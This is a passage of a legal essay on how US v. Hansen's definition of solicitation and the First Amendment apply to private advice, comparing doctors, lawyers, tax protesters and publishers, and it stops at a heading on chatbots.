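The newspaper columnist is the easiest case. He may know that some of his readers are undocumented and hope that all of them stay. But he is protected, mainly because his column does not urge a particular person to do a particular thing. Fletcher agreed that solicitation and aiding and abetting do not cover newspaper editorials or public speeches.

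The grandmother in Jackson's example, who tells a grandchild abroad that she misses him, does speak to a particular person. If she was only expressing affection, her purpose was not to get him to break the law, even though her words led him to move to the United States illegally. Barrett cited *Hicks v. United States* (1893), which held that words of encouragement count only when the speaker intends "the effect to be produced".

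The answer changes if the grandmother knows that he cannot get a visa and asks him to come anyway. She is then encouraging one person to commit one unlawful act, and she wants him to do it. Her request appears to satisfy every element of solicitation as Barrett defines it.

Kagan pressed Fletcher on a similar case, where someone tells a friend, "I really think you should stay." Fletcher conceded that the hardest version was a relative who says this knowing that the stay would be unlawful. He thought it would be "hard to say that that's covered". He said that under the case law, any amount of material help can make someone an accomplice, but courts require something more when the defendant has only tried to persuade. As a comparison, he mentioned a mother who tells her son that she does not want him to go to war.

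Barrett wrote that words may be enough, and did not adopt that extra requirement. Fletcher's answer is useful to a relative facing prosecution, but it protects them less than a rule in the opinion would have.

Jackson's example of a doctor who tells a patient that a treatment is easier to get in the United States shows how purpose differs from knowledge. The doctor may be almost certain that she will overstay to get the treatment, but if he is only giving her medical information, her overstay is not his purpose. If he instead tells her to ignore her departure date and book the operation, he still cares only about her health, but he now wants her to overstay so that she can be treated. Under Alito's distinction between intent and motive, his concern for her health is his motive, and it does not negate his intent that she overstay.

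A lawyer can also explain a client's options without recommending one. If she accurately tells a client that leaving the country may prevent a return, and lets the client decide, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she wanted an unlawful stay. Sotomayor reminded Fletcher that the government had suggested in the *Henderson* case that it could prosecute such a lawyer. Fletcher was not sure the government had gone that far, but said that this was "certainly not what we're saying now".

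A lawyer who recommends staying is at greater legal risk, because she wants a particular client to remain and knows he has no permission. Judge Collins's suggestion that clause (iv) covers only new unlawful stays would protect her if the client's stay was already unlawful. Fletcher rejected that suggestion when Barrett raised it at oral argument. The statute refers to residence that "is or will be" in violation of law, and he thought "is" showed Congress meant to include existing unlawful stays. His reading has some force, but the words might equally describe someone who is entering unlawfully at the time. The lawyer's best protection may be an as-applied challenge. Esha Bhandari, who argued for Hansen, pointed out that Congress offers lawful status to some people who have overstayed, including people who married US citizens, and that lawyers must be able to tell them so.

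The last speaker, from Gould's 2022 list, tells a tourist that she is unlikely to face serious consequences for overstaying her visa. The remark may be true, and it may remove her only reason to leave. If the speaker does not care what she does, he resembles the gun-shop owner, and Barrett's requirement of specific intent should protect him. But his remark is similar to Hansen's assurance to Nailati that immigration officers could not touch him. Someone who wanted the tourist to stay could say the same thing, so a jury would need to know more than the words.

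### Evidence of purpose

Defendants rarely announce their purpose, so juries usually infer it. Kagan noted in *Rosemond* that jurors may infer intent from all the facts and circumstances of a crime. Bhandari told the Court that the 1984 federal statute on soliciting violent crime also requires circumstances that strongly corroborate the defendant's intent. Clause (iv) has no such requirement, so a jury could in principle convict on the speaker's words alone if those words left no reasonable doubt about what the speaker wanted.

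Some statements come close to proving intent on their own. Fletcher's examples of criminal speech included a man who tells someone that he would like him to kill a business associate and will pay him for it. The offer of payment shows that the speaker wants the killing. Advice seldom contains such clear evidence, so a prosecutor would more likely rely on what the speaker knew about the listener's plans, whether he raised the subject himself, how often he repeated the advice, and what he stood to gain if the listener followed it.

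The case against Hansen had several of these features. He knew both men were worried about their visas, and he had a financial interest in keeping them in the program. The immigration agency had told him in 2012 that adult adoption did not lead to citizenship. An honest adviser might tell a client to stay because he believes a legal remedy is coming, but Hansen had good reason to know that none was. A new jury could reasonably infer that he wanted the men to stay. It could also find that he wanted only their fees, especially if they could remain in the program after leaving the country.

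Practical detail can also be evidence of intent. Fletcher told Kagan that a friend who offers support, or explains how to work without appearing on an employer's books, has moved from encouragement towards assistance. Such instructions make the unlawful stay easier and suggest that the speaker has thought about how to make it work. The inference is stronger when he gives unusual help to one person whose plans he knows than when he gives everyone detailed answers, as a careful lawyer does.

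### Whether the noncitizen must actually stay

Suppose the woman who urged her cousin to stay another year is certain his visa has expired, but he ignores her and flies home the next day. Barrett's opinion does not settle whether she has committed a crime. Barrett read clause (iv) as covering both solicitation, which requires only encouragement, and facilitation, which requires the unlawful act to happen. Jackson objected that nobody could tell from the decision which rule applied, and that this uncertainty might discourage people from speaking.

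The issue did not affect Hansen's case, because Nailati and Vosa both overstayed. The current model instruction does not resolve it, because its commentary repeats both rules and its list of elements does not separately require the jury to find that the noncitizen entered or stayed.

Whether the government must prove that an unlawful entry or stay happened would probably depend on what the defendant did. The statute punishes a person who "encourages" and does not require an actual entry or stay, so the woman who urged her cousin to stay could be guilty of solicitation even though he left. If a prosecutor relies only on help, the traditional rule for facilitation would require the unlawful act to happen. Under that rule, a man who told the cousin how to find work off the books, without urging him to stay, would have committed no offence if the cousin went home.

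## When speech is integral to a crime

The First Amendment may protect a speaker even when a statute makes encouragement a crime. Hansen's offences under clause (iv) consisted largely of things he said to Nailati and Vosa. Justice Barrett explained in one paragraph that Congress may punish such speech because it is "speech integral to unlawful conduct", a category the Court traces to a 1940s dispute over ice deliveries.

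### The cases behind the exception

In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union in Kansas City wanted ice wholesalers to stop supplying peddlers who had not joined it. Empire refused, and union members picketed its premises. The agreement they wanted would have been a crime under Missouri's law against restraint of trade, so a state court ordered the union to stop picketing. The union argued that it was only publicising true facts about a labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the order because the pickets' "sole, unlawful immediate objective" was to make Empire break the law. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Eugene Volokh in Support of Neither Party* reads the picketing as a request for a separate criminal act. The speech was very closely linked to the crime, since Empire would have committed it by doing what the pickets asked.

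*Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973) concerned a newspaper that printed job advertisements under headings such as "Male Interest" and "Female Interest". A city ordinance barred employers from choosing most workers by sex, and barred anyone else from helping them do it. The Court voted five to four to uphold an order requiring the newspaper to drop the headings for jobs the ordinance covered. Justice Lewis Powell compared the advertisements to a notice offering narcotics for sale. The speech was less closely tied to the illegal conduct than in *Giboney*, because the newspaper was not the employer and its headings only showed readers which sex an employer was likely to prefer. Powell did not ask whether the newspaper wanted anyone to discriminate.

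*United States v. Williams* (2008) upheld a federal law against offering or requesting child pornography. Michael Williams had offered to trade such pictures in an internet chat room. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions, but he distinguished them from general approval of a crime. He classed the statement "I encourage you to obtain child pornography" as abstract advocacy, which is protected, unlike recommending a particular item in order to start a transfer. A speaker who only encourages the crime has not begun an illegal exchange and leaves the listener to arrange one.

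Hansen's advice to Nailati concerned one man and one departure date, which was specific enough to identify the unlawful act. But Hansen did not propose an illegal exchange, as Williams did, and he could not put pressure on Nailati as the union did on Empire. Barrett wrote that the Court had applied the same principle "many times" and cited the three earlier cases. She did not discuss how closely advice resembles a picket line or an offer of contraband.

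### Volokh's requirement of a separate offence

In each case the speech served an offence other than the speech itself, and Volokh argues that the word "integral" requires this. In his view, speech falls within the exception when it sufficiently risks causing or threatening some other crime or tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). A legislature cannot bring speech within the exception just by outlawing it, because the only offence would then be the speech itself.

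Volokh's main examples are harassment laws that forbid messages meant to annoy or distress someone. A prosecutor might argue that such a message is integral to the crime of harassment. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument as circular in 2019, since the message was criminal only because the statute made it so. Massachusetts's highest court had accepted a version of it in 2014, reasoning that using the internet is conduct. Volokh replies that printing a newspaper is conduct in the same sense, because a press has to put ink on paper.

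In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court took a position similar to Volokh's. A Colorado law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, even just by talking. In the majority opinion (edited by Barnett and Blackman, 2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch cited Volokh's brief alongside *Giboney* and *Williams*. He held that the exception did not apply because the counsellor's words had no close causal connection to "separately unlawful conduct like a traditional crime". Her clients could lawfully do everything she discussed with them.

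The requirement of a separate offence would also limit laws on AI advice. A state that banned chatbots from giving dangerous advice could not use this exception to defend the ban when the user's own act was lawful, such as climbing a mountain alone in winter. The exception might cover advice that helps a user commit burglary, but only if the advice and the burglary were linked closely enough. In a 2020 Volokh Conspiracy post, *Sineneng-Smith and Outlawing Solicitation of Legal Conduct*, Volokh called the required closeness an important question that was "not fully settled". The Court did not settle it in *Chiles* either, because it found no separate offence.

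### "No social value"

Barrett's reason for the exception was that "[s]peech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social ..." and is therefore unprotected. She cited *Williams*, where Scalia had made the narrower point that offers to give or receive things that are illegal to possess have no social value. Barrett extended that judgement to all speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act.

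Her sentence means that speech is unprotected if the speaker intends a particular unlawful act. It does not follow that speech without that intent is protected, because the sentence gives only a sufficient condition for losing protection.

Under American law, speakers can lose a case without having wanted anyone to break the law. A newspaper that carelessly prints a false accusation against a private citizen may have to pay damages for defamation. The *Pittsburgh Press* lost its case although the Court never found that the newspaper wanted employers to discriminate. A government may also restrict speech outside the unprotected categories if the restriction survives ordinary First Amendment scrutiny. Hansen's own lawyers said so in their brief, and Barrett quoted them.

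A company whose chatbot explains how to commit a crime therefore could not cite the sentence about social value as proof that the First Amendment protects the answer, even if nobody at the company wanted the crime to happen. Barrett had no reason to consider whether a legislature may punish such advice without proof of purpose.

The sentence also doesn't settle every case in which the speaker has the intent. In footnote 5, attached to the same passage, Barrett wrote that the Court was not holding that every future use of clause (iv) would be lawful. It was also not suggesting that every use would fall within the exception, since knowing that "would require a crystal ball". A defendant can still bring an as-applied challenge under the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

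The footnote is hard to reconcile with the main text, where Barrett wrote that any speech covered by clause (iv) "stretches no further than speech integral to unlawful conduct". If that were true in every case, no as-applied challenge based on free speech could succeed. The best way to reconcile them is to treat the main text as a general description, accurate enough for an overbreadth comparison, and to leave individual cases to later courts. An immigration lawyer who advises a client to stay and apply for legal status could then argue that her advice has obvious social value, even though she intends the client to remain.

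### Encouraging a civil violation

A more developed as-applied argument depends on the difference between crimes and civil violations. Crossing the border unlawfully is a crime, and so is remaining in the country in defiance of a removal order, but overstaying a visa is generally a civil violation. The government can deport a person who overstays but usually cannot imprison him for it. Under clause (iv), however, someone who encourages him to overstay can go to prison.

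Hansen's lawyers argued that Congress may attach only civil penalties to speech that encourages a civil violation. Barrett called this the "mismatch" theory. Volokh defended it in detail in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Eugene Volokh in Support of Respondent* (2023). He began with Delilah, whom many people remember as cutting off Samson's hair, although in the Bible she has a man do it. Criminal law often treats a person who orders or solicits a crime as if he had committed it. In Volokh's view, this is why a state may punish solicitation despite the First Amendment, but it justifies only equal treatment. A state that punishes the speaker more severely than the person who acts gives speech less protection than conduct, although the First Amendment normally gives it more.

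Two justices had made similar remarks in 2020, at the argument in Evelyn Sineneng-Smith's case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Gorsuch said that not punishing speech more than the underlying conduct "would seem to be a basic First Amendment value". Justice Stephen Breyer said that the first condition for a valid law against soliciting crime is that the thing solicited is a crime.

The precedents Barrett cited do not rebut the argument, because none involved both a prison sentence for the speaker and a civil violation by the listener.

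| Case | Act that the speech served | Sanction for the speech |
|---|---|---|
| *Giboney* | A crime under Missouri law | Court order to stop picketing |
| *Pittsburgh Press* | Breach of a city ordinance on hiring | Order to drop the headings |
| *Williams* | A federal crime | Prison |
| *Hansen* | Overstaying a visa, generally a civil violation | Prison |

The theory has some historical support. Justice Jackson noted that at common law a person was guilty of solicitation only if the act solicited was a felony or a serious misdemeanour. She argued from this that clause (iv) was not a solicitation law, but the common-law rule also suggests that the traditional exception for solicitation did not extend to civil violations.

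The government objected that a legislature might make prostitution a civil offence out of sympathy for the people who sell sex, and still want to imprison those who recruit them. Volokh replied that the state could make it a crime to profit from another person's prostitution, and could then punish recruitment as integral to that crime. It could not imprison someone who merely urged another person to become a prostitute. His answer works well for pimps and brothel owners. Applied to immigration, it would let Congress make it a crime to profit from unlawful residence, but it would protect a friend who gives free advice.

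Suicide is not a crime, so on Volokh's account a person who urges someone to commit suicide is not soliciting a crime. The Minnesota Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). It then applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court upheld Minnesota's ban on speech that assists suicide but struck down its ban on speech that encourages it. A state can therefore sometimes punish harmful speech that falls outside this exception, but it has to justify the law more fully.

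Barrett called the mismatch theory "novel" and left it undecided, because clause (iv) had too many valid uses to be overbroad even if the theory was right. If a court later accepts it, the theory would cover the kind of advice Hansen gave, since Nailati and Vosa both overstayed visas. An honest friend who gave the same advice for free would have a much better case than Hansen, whose assurances were part of a fraud. Hansen might still lose because, as Barrett noted separately, the First Amendment does not protect false claims made to obtain money.

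### Solicitation and incitement

Barrett did not mention *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the leading case on speech that urges people to break the law. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a filmed rally that the Klan might have to take revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

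Solicitation, as *Hansen* defines it, also requires intent, but the unlawful act does not have to be imminent or likely. In *Crowd-Checking Forthcoming Amicus Brief*, a draft for Sineneng-Smith's case, Volokh explained why an imminence rule would make little sense for solicitation. Someone who asks his followers to kill a juror would probably want them to plan the murder carefully, and the delay does not make his request less dangerous. Similarly, urging someone to cheat on a tax return in a particular way should be solicitation whether it happens in January or just before the April deadline.

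Volokh would separate solicitation from advocacy by how specific the speech is. A call to punish all jurors who are "traitors to their race" may be protected, but a call to kill a named juror at a given address is solicitation. Without such a limit, prosecutors could avoid *Brandenburg* by charging incitement as solicitation. As early as 1874, Francis Wharton warned in his treatise on criminal law that too broad a view of solicitation would infringe the freedom of speech.

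Volokh requires more detail than Barrett did. He thought a grandmother who tells her grandson "I encourage you to stay" after his visa expires would not be soliciting a crime, because Scalia had treated similar words as advocacy in *Williams*. In his view, she would be soliciting one if she told him how to hide from the authorities. But one grandson's overstay is already a particular act, unlike the purchase of unspecified contraband. Under Barrett's definition, a prosecutor could argue that the grandmother's encouragement is specific enough without practical instructions.

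Some courts have tried to keep an imminence requirement for solicitation by reading "imminent" broadly. In 1979 a California court allowed a prosecution over a public offer of $500 to anyone who killed or seriously injured a member of the American Nazi Party, reasoning that an event some weeks away could still be imminent. Volokh agreed that the offer was solicitation but objected to the reasoning. If "imminent" can mean several weeks away, *Brandenburg* also gives political speakers less protection.

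Judge Wynn (2026), in *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi*, applied both tests to the same words. Al-Timimi lectured at an Islamic centre in Virginia. Five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he told a group of young men to leave the United States, join the mujahideen and train with Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group in Pakistan. Several of them went to its camps. A jury convicted him in 2005 on ten counts, and his sentence included life in prison. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, threw out his remaining convictions in January 2026.

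Wynn held that the speech was not incitement, because Al-Timimi had set no time for the men to act and had given few details. He accepted that solicitation and facilitation do not require imminence, but said they require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act and speech that amounts to more than "mere advocacy or encouragement of lawlessness". In his view, Al-Timimi had encouraged crimes only in general terms and had not helped anyone commit them.

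The decision shows that courts can apply *Hansen* without abandoning *Brandenburg*, but Al-Timimi's words were more specific than Wynn's description suggests. He named the group to join and the man who could put the others in touch with it, and two of his listeners applied for visas the next day. Another court might find that specific enough. The American Constitution Society (2025) noted that a leading treatise equates advising, encouraging or urging a crime with requesting one. Wynn's demand for more than encouragement is also hard to reconcile with Barrett's definition of solicitation as "the intentional encouragement of an unlawful act", unless he meant only that encouraging crime in general is not enough.

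### Hajdin's narrower test

In *Freedom of Speech and Criminal Solicitation* (2026), Nikola Hajdin argues that *Hansen* created uncertainties that risk weakening *Brandenburg*, although the Court did not claim to overrule it. If a state can punish advocacy as solicitation when the unlawful act is not imminent, solicitation must differ constitutionally from incitement, and Hajdin objects that the Court never explained how.

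The complaint is fair, but the problem predates *Hansen*. In 2008, Scalia had already put solicitation outside the First Amendment without requiring that the unlawful act be imminent. His examples mostly concerned contraband and illegal transactions, but in *Hansen* Barrett gave a general definition that a prosecutor could apply to almost any unlawful act, including an act of political protest.

The reason for requiring imminence may be part of the missing explanation. Wynn quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1919 that the government should leave "the correction of evil counsels to time" except in an emergency. Opponents can answer a public speech before anyone acts on it, but they cannot answer a private request that they never hear. This difference would justify punishing a man who privately arranges a murder for next month, but not dropping the imminence requirement for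 public speeches. Barrett's definition does not distinguish between public and private speech.

Hajdin would limit solicitation to speech that directly and intentionally encourages a specific unlawful act "likely to cause harm". He would also apply the *Hansen* rule only when advocacy of unlawful conduct has no recognised constitutional value. Advocacy with more than minimal value would remain under *Brandenburg*, as he says the Court treated it in the twentieth century.

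In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a demonstrator who said, as police cleared a street, that the crowd would take it "later". Suppose a political organiser instead tells thirty supporters to block the street outside an immigration office at nine o'clock next Monday. Volokh thought a very similar statement might well be punishable solicitation, though of a fairly minor crime. Barrett's sentence about social value supports the same result, because the organiser intends a particular unlawful act. Under *Brandenburg*, however, the First Amendment would probably protect her, since Monday is several days away.

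Under Hajdin's test, *Brandenburg* would probably govern her case, because a call to protest is political speech. That is a better result than Barrett's sentence produces. Civil disobedience has been an important part of American politics, and it is implausible that a request to take part in it has no social value. Police could still arrest the people who block the street. But the test requires judges to decide how much value an appeal to break the law has. If the organiser told her supporters to burn the office down next Monday, her motive would be just as political. Hajdin's test can treat the two appeals differently only if their value depends on the act she urges as well as on her subject.

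Private advice is a harder case for Hajdin's test. Suppose an honest friend had told Nailati, a month before his departure date, to ignore it and sleep on her sofa. Under Barrett's reading, she would have broken clause (iv), although she could bring an as-applied challenge. *Brandenburg* would protect her because the overstay was a month away. Her advice is direct, intentional and specific, so the result under Hajdin's test depends on its value and the harm it is likely to cause. She was not taking part in a public debate, so she has a weaker claim to the protection the organiser receives.

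She might still argue that her advice was unlikely to cause harm. If every breach of immigration law counts as harm, that argument fails and the harm requirement adds almost nothing to *Hansen*. The argument also fails if the risk of deportation counts, because Nailati faced that risk when he overstayed. She would have a good defence only if harm meant injury to someone other than the person who took the advice. Hajdin's test therefore protects the organiser more clearly than it protects the friend, and a chatbot answering one user's question is usually more like the friend.

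## How the law treats human advisers and instruction manuals

Doctors, tax advisers, lawyers and publishers all give people information that may help them break the law. American courts and professional bodies set limits for each long before chatbots existed. None of the authorities below concerns AI, but they show how much a human adviser may say and what state of mind makes the advice punishable.

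### A doctor's recommendation

In 1996 California voters allowed seriously ill patients to use marijuana if a doctor recommended it. The drug remained illegal under federal law, and the federal government announced that doctors who recommended it would lose their registration to prescribe controlled drugs. Patients and doctors sued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a court order against the policy in *Conant v. Walters* (2002).

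The order stopped the government from revoking a doctor's registration, or even opening an investigation, merely because the doctor had recommended marijuana out of "a sincere medical judgment". It applied even if the doctor expected the patient to use the recommendation to get marijuana illegally. The government objected that this protected crime. Chief Judge Mary Schroeder answered that a doctor does not aid and abet a crime merely by anticipating what a patient will do. The doctor must specifically intend to give the patient the means of acquiring the drug. A doctor who intended the recommendation to work like a prescription would therefore be guilty.

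Schroeder also objected that the policy punished one medical opinion, and that the government could explain what counted as a "recommendation" only by referring to what the patient believed. A patient could respond lawfully to a recommendation, for example by joining a federally approved research programme or petitioning the government to change the law.

Recommending marijuana is closer to helping a patient obtain it than Schroeder's opinion in *Conant* suggests. In California the recommendation itself lifted the state penalties for possession, so it did more than inform the patient. Judge Alex Kozinski conceded in a concurrence that this might embolden patients to buy the drug. Schroeder also considered only conspiracy and aiding and abetting. A doctor who urges a patient to use marijuana probably wants the patient to do so, and a prosecutor could call that solicitation as *Hansen* defines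 it. *Conant* is therefore stronger authority for protecting a doctor who only foresees that a patient will obtain marijuana than for protecting one who urges the patient to use it.

### Tax protesters and their audiences

In early 1975 Gordon Buttorff and Charles Dodge spoke at public meetings in Iowa and Wisconsin to audiences that included workers from a John Deere tractor plant. They talked mostly about the Bible, the Constitution and their belief that the graduated income tax was unconstitutional. When people asked questions afterwards, the two men explained how to fill in a form so that an employer would stop withholding tax. Fifteen workers filed false forms, and a jury convicted both speakers of aiding and abetting. In *United States v. Buttorff*, Judge Ross (1978) upheld the convictions for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa.

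Ross called it "a close question" because nearly all the evidence concerned what the men had said. Only one worker described any other help, testifying that Buttorff had brought a form to his father's home. Ross used Learned Hand's test for the mental state, under which a helper must want the crime to happen and try to make it succeed. He found enough evidence because both men opposed the tax, wanted to end it and encouraged others to evade it. He accepted that their speeches did not incite imminent lawlessness as *Brandenburg* describes, but concluded that the First Amendment did not protect them because they went beyond arguing for tax reform and taught listeners how to evade the tax.

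Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, gave speakers more protection in a similar case, *United States v. Freeman* (1985). John Freeman held seminars where he showed people how to report their wages as non-taxable. A jury convicted him on fourteen counts of helping and counselling others to file false returns. Kennedy reversed twelve of the convictions because the trial judge had told the jury that free speech was not an issue.

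Some evidence on those twelve counts suggested that Freeman had only criticised the tax laws in general. He had also told some audiences to check his advice because he was not a lawyer. Kennedy held that the jury should have considered whether Freeman intended to produce an imminent crime and whether his words were likely to do so. If not, the First Amendment protected him.

The other two counts concerned Lonnie Prather, who had asked Freeman to check that he was following the instructions. Freeman drafted a return for him, then reviewed and approved two forms that Prather had filled in. Kennedy upheld these convictions. He wrote that free speech would have been no defence even if Freeman had helped only by speaking, because the advice was so closely tied to the false filing.

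Kennedy required imminence for speech at public meetings, and Ross did not. *Hansen*'s definition of solicitation is closer to Ross's view, but Kennedy's treatment of Prather is more useful for private advice. Freeman taught Prather the same method he taught his seminar audiences, but he lost his free-speech defence when he applied it to Prather's return just before Prather filed it.

### What a lawyer may explain

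The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with variations, make a similar distinction for lawyers. Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to counsel or assist a client in conduct that she "knows is criminal or fraudulent". She may still discuss the legal consequences of anything the client proposes and help him make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means or whether it is valid.

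Under the official comment to the rule, a lawyer does not become a party to a crime just because her client uses her advice to commit it. The comment allows her to give an honest opinion about the likely consequences of the client's conduct, but not to recommend ways of committing a crime "with impunity". These instructions can conflict when a lawyer truthfully tells a client that the authorities almost never prosecute a certain offence. She is describing a likely consequence, but she may also be removing his only reason to obey the law.

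Rule 1.2(d) requires actual knowledge, which a disciplinary body may infer from the circumstances. It is a standard for professional discipline, so a lawyer who breaks it may lose her licence without having committed a crime. Overstaying a visa is generally a civil violation and so not necessarily "criminal or fraudulent". An immigration lawyer could therefore advise a client to overstay without breaking the rule and still risk prosecution under clause (iv).

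### The publisher of a murder manual

In January 1992 James Perry ordered a manual on contract killing from the publisher Paladin Enterprises. In March 1993 he murdered Mildred Horn, her son Trevor and the boy's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's former husband had plotted the murders with him. The manual encouraged readers to go through with the crime and gave detailed instructions, and Perry followed a number of them. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him.

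Paladin wanted the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds before trial. To isolate that issue, it formally conceded that it had marketed the manual to attract and assist criminals, had intended them to use it to plan murders, and had assisted Perry. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) and allowed the families to go to trial.

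Judge Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime but not instruction in how to commit it. The First Amendment therefore did not bar the families' claim, at least if the publisher had the specific purpose of assisting crime. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff may need to show only that the crime was a natural consequence of the defendant's act. Luttig thought the First Amendment might require more when the act was speech, and might rule out liability for a publisher who merely knew that someone could misuse the information. He did not have to decide, because Paladin had conceded that its purpose was to assist crime.

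That concession limits the case as a precedent, because plaintiffs would normally struggle to prove purpose. Paladin made it only for its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, and kept the right to contest it later. In return, the families conceded that Paladin had also marketed the book to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who read about crime for entertainment. Both sides agreed that the company had not known about Perry's plans. Luttig called the case "unique in the law" and predicted that plaintiffs would almost never find comparable evidence against a news organisation, a film-maker or the publisher of an ordinary instruction book.

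He added that a jury could find purpose even without the concession, from the book's declared aim and its open promotion of murder. The case settled before any jury considered the point. In his 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh doubted that the concession was true. Paladin had no evident reason to want strangers killed, and probably preferred that its readers never act on the book, because a murder could bring legal trouble. It wanted sales, much as Hansen may have wanted only his customers' fees. But a publisher that aims its advertising at criminals gives a jury better evidence of purpose than one that only knows some of its readers are criminals.

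The manual carried notices that it was for information and academic study only. Luttig dismissed them as a way to titillate buyers. Kennedy gave more weight to Freeman's warning to check his advice, because a jury might have believed that Freeman meant it. A disclaimer is therefore evidence about the speaker's state of mind, and its value depends on what else the speaker said.

| Authority | Advice it allows | Advice that can bring liability | Speaker's state of mind |
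|---|---|---|---|
| *Conant* | A sincere recommendation of marijuana | Providing the means to obtain it | Specific intent to help the patient obtain it |
| *Buttorff* | Arguing for tax reform | Teaching a method of evasion | Wanting the evasion to succeed |
| *Freeman* | General criticism of tax law | Checking a false return | Wilfulness; for the seminars, intent to produce an imminent crime |
| Model Rule 1.2(d) | Explaining legal consequences | Counselling or assisting a crime or fraud | Knowledge that the conduct is criminal or fraudulent |
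| *Rice* | Abstract advocacy and news reporting | Instructions meant to assist murder | Purpose, which Paladin conceded |

### Information with lawful and criminal uses

Most dangerous information has more lawful uses than a murder manual. Volokh's examples include a chemistry textbook that discusses explosives, a realistic crime novel, an article about a security flaw in an operating system and a newspaper report that names a witness. All of these are *crime-facilitating speech*, meaning speech that gives people information useful for committing crimes, whether or not the speaker wants the crimes committed. The speaker usually cannot limit the audience to honest people.

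Removing the dangerous details from speech can remove its value. Suppose a critic argues that a government scheme for tracing guns will fail because criminals can easily alter the marks that a gun leaves on bullets. If she may not explain how, her readers have little reason to believe her. A law that bans the explanation therefore also weakens a lawful argument about policy. *Hansen* does not resolve this problem, because it concerns speakers who want to bring about a specific unlawful act.

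#### Purpose

The rule closest to *Hansen* would punish only speakers who want the crime to happen. Volokh objects that people who publish dangerous information rarely have that aim. They may want to make money, entertain readers, expose government misconduct or resist censorship. After the lawsuit led Paladin to withdraw its manual, several people posted the text online. Many of them apparently wanted only to defy censorship. This rule would not cover them, even though their copies were just as useful to a murderer.

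Volokh also fears that jurors will have to guess at purpose, and will assume the worst about people whose politics they dislike. *Buttorff* supports his concern, since Ross counted the defendants' opposition to the income tax as evidence that they wanted to help people evade it. The objection is weaker for advice given in private conversation, where there may be evidence of purpose like that against Hansen.

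#### Knowledge about a particular listener

Volokh would instead allow punishment when someone gives information to a few people, knowing they are likely to use it for crime. He imagines a retired burglar whose friend asks how to disable an alarm. The burglar tells him to give up the plan and wants no share of the money, but explains the method out of friendship. His explanation is as useful to the friend as it would be if he wanted the burglary to happen. It also contributes nothing to public debate, because only the friend hears it.

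The Fourth Circuit accepted a rule of this kind in December 2025, in *United States v. Arthur*. Arthur sold manuals and training on weapons and explosives. An FBI informant told Arthur that he wanted to be ready for federal agents, who had visited his house and would probably return. Arthur spent three hours advising him on how to defend the house, partly with explosives. A federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use explosives, knowing that the person intends to use the lesson for a federal crime of violence. The opinions excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) disagree over whether knowledge is enough.

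Judge Steven Agee, writing for the majority, acknowledged that aiding and abetting requires the helper to share the criminal's intent, while this statute requires only knowledge. He called that "a distinction without a difference" under the First Amendment, because the teacher helps the crime either way. He therefore treated most of the speech the statute covers as integral to criminal conduct.

Judge Roger Gregory dissented, citing *Hansen* for the view that this exception depends on the speaker's own intent. He wrote that speakers know what they intend but can be unsure about their listeners, and that a jury may infer knowledge if a speaker deliberately ignored warning signs. In his example, a professor due to lecture on the physics of combustion receives a letter from someone planning violence, and she could face prosecution if she gives the lecture anyway.

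Agee had the better reading of *Hansen*, because Justice Barrett did not hold that speech without such intent is protected. His other main argument, that the informant could not have carried out his plan without Arthur's lessons, was weaker. Gregory quoted a 1997 Justice Department report acknowledging that anyone could easily find such instructions in reference books and on the internet.

Gregory's professor shows why a knowledge rule needs a further limit. Agee wrote that the speaker must know about a specified person's plans while teaching. That requirement would not clearly protect the professor if the letter named its sender. Volokh's version would protect her more reliably because it covers only speech to a few people who are all likely to misuse it, and most of her audience came to learn physics.

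#### The size of the audience

Some of these results suggest a simpler rule that protects publications, which usually reach many lawful readers, and leaves private instruction open to punishment. Volokh compares a shop that sells alcohol to a customer it knows is under age with a brewer that supplies a college town. The brewer can be sure that some of its beer will reach minors, but it acts lawfully because it also serves adults and cannot separate the two groups.

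Audience size alone is a poor test, however. *Rice* allowed a claim over a book that had sold about 13,000 copies, and Luttig wrote that a wide audience does not protect someone whose purpose is to assist crime. He relied on *United States v. Barnett* (1982), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a man who sold drug-making instructions by mail had no automatic First Amendment defence. Advice given to only one person can also be innocent, as when a doctor warns a patient that two medicines are lethal together.

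#### Lack of lawful use

A legislature could also ban information that has almost no lawful use, whoever receives it. Volokh tentatively supports this for computer passwords and social security numbers, which add little to any debate when published. But very few kinds of information have so little lawful use. Luttig thought a jury could find that the murder manual had no legitimate value, but Volokh believes that most of its readers were curious or wanted vicarious thrills. Courts normally treat entertainment as a lawful use, even when they find it distasteful.

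Volokh would make one more exception, for speech that facilitates extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack, even if some valuable speech were lost. He admits that the category is hard to define and that governments might stretch it to cover lesser dangers.

Of these proposals, a test based on what the adviser knows about a particular listener fits private advice best. It covers the retired burglar, whom a purpose test might miss, but not the chemistry textbook. Such knowledge is hard to prove, because a court must decide how much the adviser knew from what the listener told him.

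### How a chatbot compares

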